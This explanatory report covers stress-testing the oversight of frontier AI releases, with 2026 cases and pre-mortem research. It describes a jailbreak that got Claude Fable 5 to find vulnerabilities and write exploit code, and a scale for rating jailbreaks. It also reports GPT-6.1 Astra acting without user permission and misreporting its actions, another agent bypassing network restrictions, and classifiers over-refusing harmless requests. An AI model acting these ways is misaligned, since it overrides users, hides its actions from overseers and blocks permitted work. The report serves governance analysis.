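# Scenario exercises that test the oversight of AI model releases

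## Who decides on a model release, and what a stress test of oversight examines

In a scenario exercise on an AI release, the people who would decide whether to release a powerful model to the public, or stand-ins for them, receive an invented model, invented test results and a deadline, and work out what they would do. Armed forces and emergency services have long rehearsed decisions this way. The method suits AI because several parties may have a say over one release: the managers and the board of the company that built the model, and public bodies in more than one country. Their powers overlap and their written rules are open to interpretation, and they may notice only under pressure that they read the same rule differently. An exercise lets them find that out while little is at stake.

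The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances. The definition in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from the Center for American Progress, a policy institute in Washington, covers any general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones now in existence. A model's oversight arrangement consists of the rules, bodies and habits that determine who may approve, delay, restrict or stop its release.

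### How a frontier model reaches the public

Once the developer (the company that builds the model) has trained a model, its staff measure what the model can do by setting it tasks that stand in for dangerous work, such as finding a flaw in software and writing code that exploits it. The same model solves more tasks when testers give it better tools, more attempts and more computing time, so a low score may reflect a weak model or inadequate testing. The results also depend on the scoring rules. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out many steps without human prompting), gave an example in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so they miss a serious mistake it made along the way. No standard process exists yet for testing how safely agents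 act in the real world.

The developer then compares the results with its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which protections before release. The level at which a dangerous capability requires more protection is called a capability threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for instance, has two, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Such thresholds are mostly defined in words, so someone has to judge whether a set of scores amounts to the capability described.

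Safeguards are measures that limit what users can do with a released model, such as filters that block dangerous requests or monitoring that leads the company to close suspicious accounts. Testers attack these too, to see how easily they fail. Management then uses both sets of results to decide on the release. The company can release the model to everyone, release it only to vetted users, or delay it, and can withdraw it after release. A board or board committee may review the choice, and government testers may examine the model before launch. Many releases happen in stages. For example, OpenAI gave a small group of trusted partners access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and launched it generally in July.

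These steps have no fixed order. Government testing may begin while the company is still building its safeguards, and a board may learn of a result only after management has chosen a release date.

### What each party can do, as of early December 2026

Management has the most power over a release. It wrote the safety framework and can amend it, chooses the tests, sees the results first, and sets the terms for outside evaluators. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press noted that the companies can limit those firms' access or do without their evaluations.

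Under ordinary company law, directors can overrule managers and dismiss the chief executive. But they may not be able to do so in time, because a board meets at intervals and depends on management for most of what it knows. Some developers have therefore set up special bodies. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no financial stake in the company, can influence releases indirectly, through its power to elect a majority of the directors.

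Here, a regulator is any public body that can test, restrict or stop a release, whether or not a law names it as an AI regulator. The European Commission has the clearest legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw the model. It can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not make developers wait for approval before launch, and the Commission's strongest powers apply to models already on the market.

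The United States has no comparable statute. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still reported no comprehensive federal legislation. Federal testing rests on an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave agencies sixty days to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with officials. The 30 days thus run up to the first limited release, which may come well before the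 public launch. A clause in the order's section on testing also bars reading that section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

That clause came after some officials had likened the planned scheme to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. The White House called off the signing of a nearly identical draft in May, after what *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) described as an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. The draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. The commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* welcomed the cut to 30 days, arguing that 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle, but it also expected every leading developer to take part, willingly or not.

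The scheme is voluntary on paper, but ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which forced the company to suspend public access to Claude Fable 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress concludes that the administration now effectively runs a licensing system, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with quite different politics, concludes the same. OpenAI's compliance is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it, since a company may agree to such a request for its own reasons. The government's power to force the June suspension came from export-control law, not the testing order, so federal officials can stop a release even though the order alone suggests they can't.

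The administration finalised its framework for testing AI models in August and has kept it private, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it. People familiar with the matter told Politico that the vetting would apply only to the top models of US developers, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Semafor's columnist is not worried by the secrecy, because he thinks nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe and there is little to hide. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some review before release is reasonable, but distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds, fixed timelines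 and accountable outcomes, from merely reserving discretion. She points out that export-control rules have for decades combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with classified methods of assessment. Her argument is the stronger one for anybody who has to plan a release, because a company can plan around a classified test if it at least knows which models must take it and how long the answer will take.

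A second federal tester, the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing, has grown weaker. Recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

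On 29 September 2026 the president and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises to maintain internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems they find. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. The accord also gives nobody the power to stop a release. It may still gain some legal weight, because its text allows for the measures to become law later, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence'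 safety accord with tech CEOs*. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) adds that such promises can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met the companies. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will "aim" to meet by the January date to review compliance. Reporting to the government may eventually become compulsory. A new federal task force is to consider whether developers should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches and of attempts to get round their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump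 launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

States have moved faster than Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also legislated on frontier developers. The California and New York laws do not require a permit for a release, but California's lets the state enforce the developer's own framework, which makes a loosely worded threshold a legal risk.

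The state laws may not last in their present form. The administration has tried to displace state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) stresses that none of these is a statute. In July, two members of the House, one from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The original bill would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but the full text is not yet public. Democrats won both chambers of Congress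 in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that one business group called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, which Congress has not yet created.

### What a stress test of oversight examines

In a bank stress test, supervisors assume a severe recession and calculate whether the bank would survive it. A stress test of an oversight arrangement presents an invented release to the parties who would have a say over a real one. Its organisers observe what each party decides and why, and what happens when the decisions differ. For example, a board may believe it can delay a launch while management believes the board can only advise. Without such a test, this disagreement can go unnoticed for years, until the board wants to delay a real launch.

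Unlike people who test a model to find out what it can do, the organisers of a stress test of oversight make up the scores, and the participants decide what follows from them. An auditor compares a company's records with its promises, checking, for example, that staff ran the tests listed in the framework and that the right officer signed the result. A company can pass that audit without knowing what it would do with a result just short of a threshold. Incident-response drills are the most similar to stress tests, since they also use an invented event. But a drill begins after something has gone wrong, and the participants practise an existing plan, often against the clock. Before a release there may be no agreed plan to practise, and reasonable people may want different outcomes.

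Most stress tests of oversight use one or more of three methods. In a pre-mortem, participants imagine that a plan has already failed and write down why. An organisational red team is a group assigned to attack a plan or decision process by argument, unlike a model red team, which tries to break a model's safeguards. In a tabletop exercise, participants take roles and discuss how to respond to an invented event as it unfolds.

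### The invented case

One fictional release will serve to try out each method. It describes no real company or model.

> In this invented case, a developer has a new model ready. It solves 6 of 20 hard cyber-attack tasks in the developer's own tests. An outside tester, who tries harder to draw out what the model can do, gets it to solve 9. The developer's safety framework sets the capability threshold at "about half". A rival launches in two weeks, and the regulator has ten working days to comment.

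The two scores, 30 and 45 per cent, could both be correct, because the testers made different efforts. The framework's wording does not make clear which score it refers to. An attacker with time and money might resemble the outside tester more than the developer's staff, which is a reason to use the outside tester's score. But management can argue that it set the threshold with its own way of testing in mind, and that a harder test should have a higher threshold.

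The threshold of "about half" is also imprecise. The outside tester's nine successes are one short of half the twenty tasks, and each additional success raises the score by five percentage points. If the tasks were a random sample of all tasks of that kind, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval (Wilson's) would run from about 15 to 52 per cent for the developer's result and from about 26 to 66 per cent for the outside tester's. Both ranges include half, so the parties cannot determine from statistics alone whether the model has crossed the threshold. A larger set of tasks would take time to build and run.

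If the regulator uses its full ten working days, or two calendar weeks, its comment will arrive around when the rival launches, so a developer that wants to be first has to decide before hearing from the regulator. The case does not specify whether an unfavourable comment would bind the developer to anything, or whether management has to show the directors the outside tester's result before choosing a date.

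## How developers, boards and regulators have disagreed over real releases

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model three days after its public release, although federal testers had examined the model beforehand. Both sides have since given their accounts, journalists have reconstructed much of what happened, and an official has answered questions about it in Congress. The case can therefore serve as a standard for exercises on AI releases. A good exercise should bring out disagreements like those in this case, including the ones the parties did not expect.

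### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor before the release. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let it use Anthropic's models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In April Anthropic gave Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software, to 12 US technology and financial firms, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. About 40 more US companies followed. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how this programme, called Glasswing, then damaged Washington's trust in the company. The government approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one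 of these, a South Korean telecoms firm, of ties to China. According to the Washington Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before the next model came out.

Anthropic released that model on 9 June in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for Glasswing partners. Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like help with an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), one party's account, says the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that US and British government testers, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the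 safeguards before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal one unlocks a wide range of harmful uses at once.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a more limited jailbreak within days, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that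 evening or the next morning.

Administration officials and a source at Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. One official told Axios that the administration had spoken with Anthropic for hours early that day and failed to persuade it to withdraw the model. Another told Politico that officials had been "begging them for hours to work with us", a remark repeated in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The source at Anthropic instead described a call at about 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which spoke to people briefed on the discussions, puts the call at 1:15 p.m. and also reports the lack of detail.

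At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an "is-informed letter", a private notice to one company of an extra licence requirement. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

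#### Why the government acted

Officials have given several reasons, which are not entirely consistent. The letter cited a risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Albergotti (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reporting that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos.

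David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as no serious risk and refused to fix it. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", and several sources said the government had told Anthropic to regard this release as the first test of the president's June order on AI testing. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had refused nothing and had received no details to act on.

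Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the fullest on-the-record explanation when he testified to a House committee in July. He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the department's AI testing centre. His account is hard to reconcile with the Inquirer's report that the department's own review of Fable 5 had found no significant concerns. The centre may have changed its view within days, or officials elsewhere may have given Amazon's findings more weight than the centre did.

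#### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. The jailbreak had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports that three less capable models (its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, much older model.

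Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had given her the report, but her reading counts for more than the company's own. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter that asked the government to lift the controls and argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

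The comparison with weaker models is good evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but less informative about what someone else might have obtained with the same technique and more time. Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, which would make the comparison largely irrelevant. Anthropic denies that the technique exposed any such ability, and the officials offered no public evidence that it did.

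#### How the dispute ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but two days later the talks had reached an impasse. The company then trained a new classifier, which by its own figures blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It said the government's testers had tried both the old and the new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If the testers did think that of the original safeguards, it is even harder to see what evaluation Kessler had in mind.

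The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and the system passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained after the relaunch that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US companies and federal agencies, which numbered over 100 according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to work with the government on protocols for its present and future models and to report malicious activity. In a letter reported by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman for Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence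 requirement if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

#### Anthropic's four criteria for a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of any agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Developers do not know which findings to fix first, and governments do not know when to step in. It has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria, in a draft that it is working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

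- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already allow;
- breadth of capability gain: how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for;
- ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack;
- discoverability: how easily somebody else could obtain the technique.

The Amazon jailbreak would score low on capability gain and breadth based on Anthropic's evidence, but high on both based on the officials' version. With the scale, the two sides would at least have seen that they disagreed about those two points, and they could have tested both.

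Capability gain depends on what other tools can do, so as rival models improve, the same jailbreak gets a lower score even if the total danger from all of them is rising. This weakness benefits developers. The draft also doesn't specify how to combine the four scores or what total would justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic says it will start on countermeasures at once for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. That promise covers only Anthropic's own response, not when a government should overrule the company.

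### Four kinds of disagreement

The parties to the Fable 5 dispute disagreed about several things. Asking what would have ended each disagreement helps to separate them.

A disagreement over facts is about what the evidence shows, and better evidence could settle it. One such disagreement was over whether the jailbreak gave access to the model's full cyber abilities. Experts from both sides could have jointly tested the technique on Fable 5 and on weaker models, using a wider range of tasks. Anthropic, Amazon and the government did review the evidence together, but only after the suspension. In the invented case, everybody can accept the scores of 6 and 9 out of 20, but a disagreement over facts arises if management denies that a real attacker would try as hard as the outside tester did.

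A disagreement over thresholds is about how much risk is acceptable, and it can persist when everybody accepts the same evidence. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently build these. It aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and argued that withdrawing models over narrow ones would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. But that follows only if a narrow jailbreak is equally worrying in every model. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats, because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Somebody who believes this can reasonably demand stronger safeguards for Fable 5 than for other developers' models. Disagreements over evidence and over thresholds are easy to confuse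 unless somebody asks for a separate numerical judgement on each, because a person who says "this model is too dangerous" may be making a claim about either.

The third dispute is about authority, meaning who may decide on a release and by what procedure. Anthropic wanted Congress to pass a statute giving the government the power to stop a release, with a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that officials complained the company had failed to "honor" the June order. That order set up a voluntary scheme, so the complaint makes sense only if officials expected more from developers than the text required.

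The letter's legal basis was also contested. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers that Congress had not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Kessler told the House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but they do not have to formally approve an is-informed letter. One official could therefore remove a model from the market worldwide by signing a letter. Governments whose citizens were using the model had no say, and Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying.

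Finally, the parties may disagree over who knew what, when they knew it, and whether they had enough time to respond. Such disagreements did a lot of damage in June. Anthropic spent Friday arguing that the jailbreak was minor. If some officials were also acting on a suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos, no evidence about the jailbreak could have satisfied them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had never raised Chinese access in those conversations. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been reachable. An official told Fox Business that the company had described him as away at a wellness retreat, while a source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

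Amazon had no formal role in the oversight arrangement, but its report triggered the suspension. An exercise that includes only management, the board and a regulator would leave out a company like Amazon, which invests in the developer, tests its models and has influence with the Treasury Secretary. An exercise based only on the June order would also have missed the legal power that the government used.

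The role of Anthropic's directors is unknown. The company's two posts don't mention the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and neither do the reconstructions by Axios and by Herrera and Nolan, in which Amodei and other company officials speak for the company. Management may have consulted directors privately. But only about four hours passed between the afternoon call and the letter, and a board that had not decided in advance how to respond in such a case would have struggled to contribute much.

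### GPT-5.6: a limited release at the government's request

The next dispute, two weeks later, was much quieter. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the capabilities of GPT-5.6 before launch. On 26 June it announced that only a small group of vetted partners would get the model at first. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* quotes OpenAI calling this "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". The company also said the arrangement should not become permanent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had nothing against extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

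He objected to the government's authority over access. Nobody argued publicly about what the model could do. Altman told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which draws on reporting by The Information.

Government officials also disagreed among themselves. The phased release had come out of talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. After OpenAI shared its plan with senior officials, Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off. A developer in that position can reach an agreement with some officials without knowing whether the rest of the government will accept it. An exercise cannot reproduce this problem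 if a single participant plays the regulator.

The threshold was unclear as well. The official who spoke to Axios in June said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, so that it could check whether its own national security systems were "hardened enough". On that reading, the threshold depends partly on how a new model compares with a competitor's, which a developer can test at least roughly, and partly on the state of the government's defences, which the developer cannot measure.

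The essay *What Should Be Done*, whose author has a tie to OpenAI, argued at the time that not even the administration knew what a developer had to do to get permission. He predicted that the administration would refuse every request for a general release until somebody wrote a safety standard. The prediction was too strong, since Fable 5 returned within days and GPT-5.6 went on general release in July, both before the administration had finalised its testing framework. His complaint about the missing requirements was better founded, because both companies got their releases through private negotiation, which gives the next developer little guidance.

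Reports on GPT-5.6 describe Altman dealing with the government but do not mention OpenAI's directors. No public record shows whether the board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed this release or had a view on letting officials approve customers.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a developer stops its own release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release after its own tests. The model sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user's permission, or used external tools when that was unsafe, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

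Jain described the decision as a trade-off. The new model was better than its predecessor at persisting until it finished difficult tasks, but OpenAI found it hard to combine that persistence with keeping to the limits a user had set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The company planned to investigate what had made the model worse and to keep refining it. Three days before news of the shelving, OpenAI had disclosed that a different model, acting as an agent, had bypassed network restrictions during training, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

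The decision depended on a threshold that somebody had to set for how much unreliable behaviour was acceptable. It is not public whether anybody disagreed about it. Product managers may have argued for October, or everybody may have accepted the safety team's judgement at once. Outsiders also cannot tell how close the decision was. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal's report did not identify them, and Jain gave no figure for the threshold. The account also comes from the company, which had an interest in appearing careful after a summer of security incidents.

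OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaves when working for an ordinary user. Capability thresholds don't cover this, because they concern what a model could help somebody do. If an exercise's invented test results contained only capability scores, participants would have no chance to stop a release on these grounds.

The press reports do not mention OpenAI's board or its Safety and Security Committee, although the committee has the power to delay a release over safety. They do not mention any request from a regulator either.

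### GPT-4 in India: a test without approval

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, separate from OpenAI's board of directors, to review new models before release. In June 2024 Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the safety board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later acknowledged that they had included an early version of the model and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand.

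The review did not take place, so nobody got as far as arguing over facts or thresholds. The dispute was about the panel's authority and perhaps also the meaning of its rules, since a company might believe that a small trial does not count as a release. Rules written for public launches allow that interpretation, and a staged release makes it more tempting because each stage is only slightly larger than the last.

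This is the only one of the four cases in which the directors' part is on record, and they learned of the matter late and by accident. Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist*, her 2025 book on Altman, that an OpenAI employee mentioned the missed review to an independent director who was leaving a board meeting. Altman had not brought it up in the meeting. The directors could have questioned him about the test or insisted on a review before it went any further, but until then they did not know that the test existed. In November 2023, eight months after GPT-4's release, they dismissed him and said that he had not been consistently candid with them, without naming this or any other episode.

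## Pre-mortems: explaining a failure that has not happened

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem so that people voice their doubts while the group is still together and can still change the plan. With the GPT-4 test in India, people voiced them on the way out of the meeting instead.

### Klein's procedure

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise that begins with a briefing on the plan. The leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and the team takes this as given. Over the next few minutes, each person independently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally not mention because they seem impolitic. At one large company, an executive wrote that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest waned when the chief executive retired.

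Next, the leader asks each person in turn, starting with the project manager, to read out one reason that nobody has given yet. The rounds continue until every reason has been read out. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the reasons and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), an association of companies that work at US Department of Energy sites, describes a stricter version in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*. Nobody may talk during the writing, which can last 20 minutes, and the whole team works out a response to each risk before leaving the room.

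In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners of air campaigns. During the pre-mortem, a member who had said nothing in the long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers had already written a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Neither the problem nor the shortcut had come up in the kickoff meeting.

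### Why people hold back, and what the method changes

Early in a project, a colleague who points out problems can seem obstructive or disloyal. People therefore often keep their criticism to themselves even when the leader asks for it, according to McKinsey Quarterly. Klein once demonstrated this in a workshop he taught. McDermott (2023), who attended, recalls that he gave participants time to read the agenda and then asked for comments. Nobody spoke, although she had noticed oddities in the order of events.

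When the leader declares that the plan has failed, a doubter no longer has to argue that it could. People also now look clever by finding a good explanation for the failure. At an earlier pre-mortem with Klein, McDermott felt pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged in the room. In a pre-mortem everybody criticises the plan at once, whereas a devil's advocate does so alone and on instruction.

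Hindsight bias is another reason to expect more from an exercise that declares the failure a fact. People find an event more predictable once they know that it happened. *Hindsight Bias* (2012) gives the example of a voter who put Barack Obama's chances at about 60 per cent when the Democrats nominated him, and who concludes after his victory that they must have been at least 80 per cent. This bias is normally a problem because it stops people from recalling how uncertain they were. A pre-mortem leader uses it by having people treat the failure as a fact, so that they stop debating whether it could happen and look for how it did. But a good story about a failure can also make it seem likelier than it is, so nobody should read the resulting list as an estimate of risk.

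EFCOG warns that the most vocal members dominate ordinary brainstorming, while the others follow them or go off on a tangent. Writing alone first helps prevent this, because someone who has already written down a reason is less likely to drop it when the boss gives a different one. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) cites a meta-analysis in which groups that brainstormed together produced fewer unique ideas than people working individually. The paper's own experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between individual and group pre-mortems, but it was too small to detect a modest one. It also reported only the students' confidence in a plan and their understanding of it, which are weak evidence of what anyone held back.

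### What the experiments measured

In research published in 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington compared how people explain an event when they imagine that it has certainly occurred and when they consider only that it may occur. Collins's *The premortem* reports that certainty increased the number of reasons people gave by about 30 per cent, but the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. Advocates of pre-mortems often claim, based on this figure, that the method makes people 30 per cent better at finding the causes of a failure.

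Klein's article turned this into a 30 per cent gain in "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". EFCOG, relying on Klein, claims a gain of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks. Neither claim follows from a count of reasons. Somebody who lists thirteen reasons instead of ten has listed 30 per cent more, but the extra three may be trivial or wrong, and nobody can call a reason correct without knowing why the event happened. The 1989 paper was more modest. It said that looking back on a future event "might improve decision making", in a passage quoted in FM magazine's *The premortem* (2012). Its result is a good argument for telling participants that the failure has happened, but it provides no evidence that projects with a pre-mortem fail less often.

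Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the pre-mortem method in 2010. They had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an outbreak of H1N1 influenza under five conditions. Collins reports that students who imagined the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its drawbacks or its pros and cons. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, which can't be established from a confidence rating. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. That group may have found better solutions, or the exercise may simply have reassured them. A board that watches management list twenty dangers and twenty remedies could likewise become too comfortable with a release.

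Keysor and colleagues later tested whether imagining any outcome would have the same effect. Their 53 students read a plan that gave users five days to change their email passwords in response to a possible breach of a university's network. Some imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded, and some did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure differed in confidence from those who did the unrelated task. This suggests that assuming failure matters, not just imagining the future, but the sample was small and the plan very simple. Much of this evidence comes from the method's inventor, Klein, who worked on the first study, and a regular collaborator, Veinott, who worked on both.

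Other researchers did measure quality, in a trial that compared the pre-mortem with brainstorming (Gallop, *How to Catch a Black Swan*). According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility in a blind review. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that scored above 70 on both, and proposed more effective changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, and the pre-mortem teams were also better at spotting the rare and serious risks that the original planners had missed. This trial is the best evidence for the method so far, but it used one scenario and, given the team sizes, only about 17 to 25 teams.

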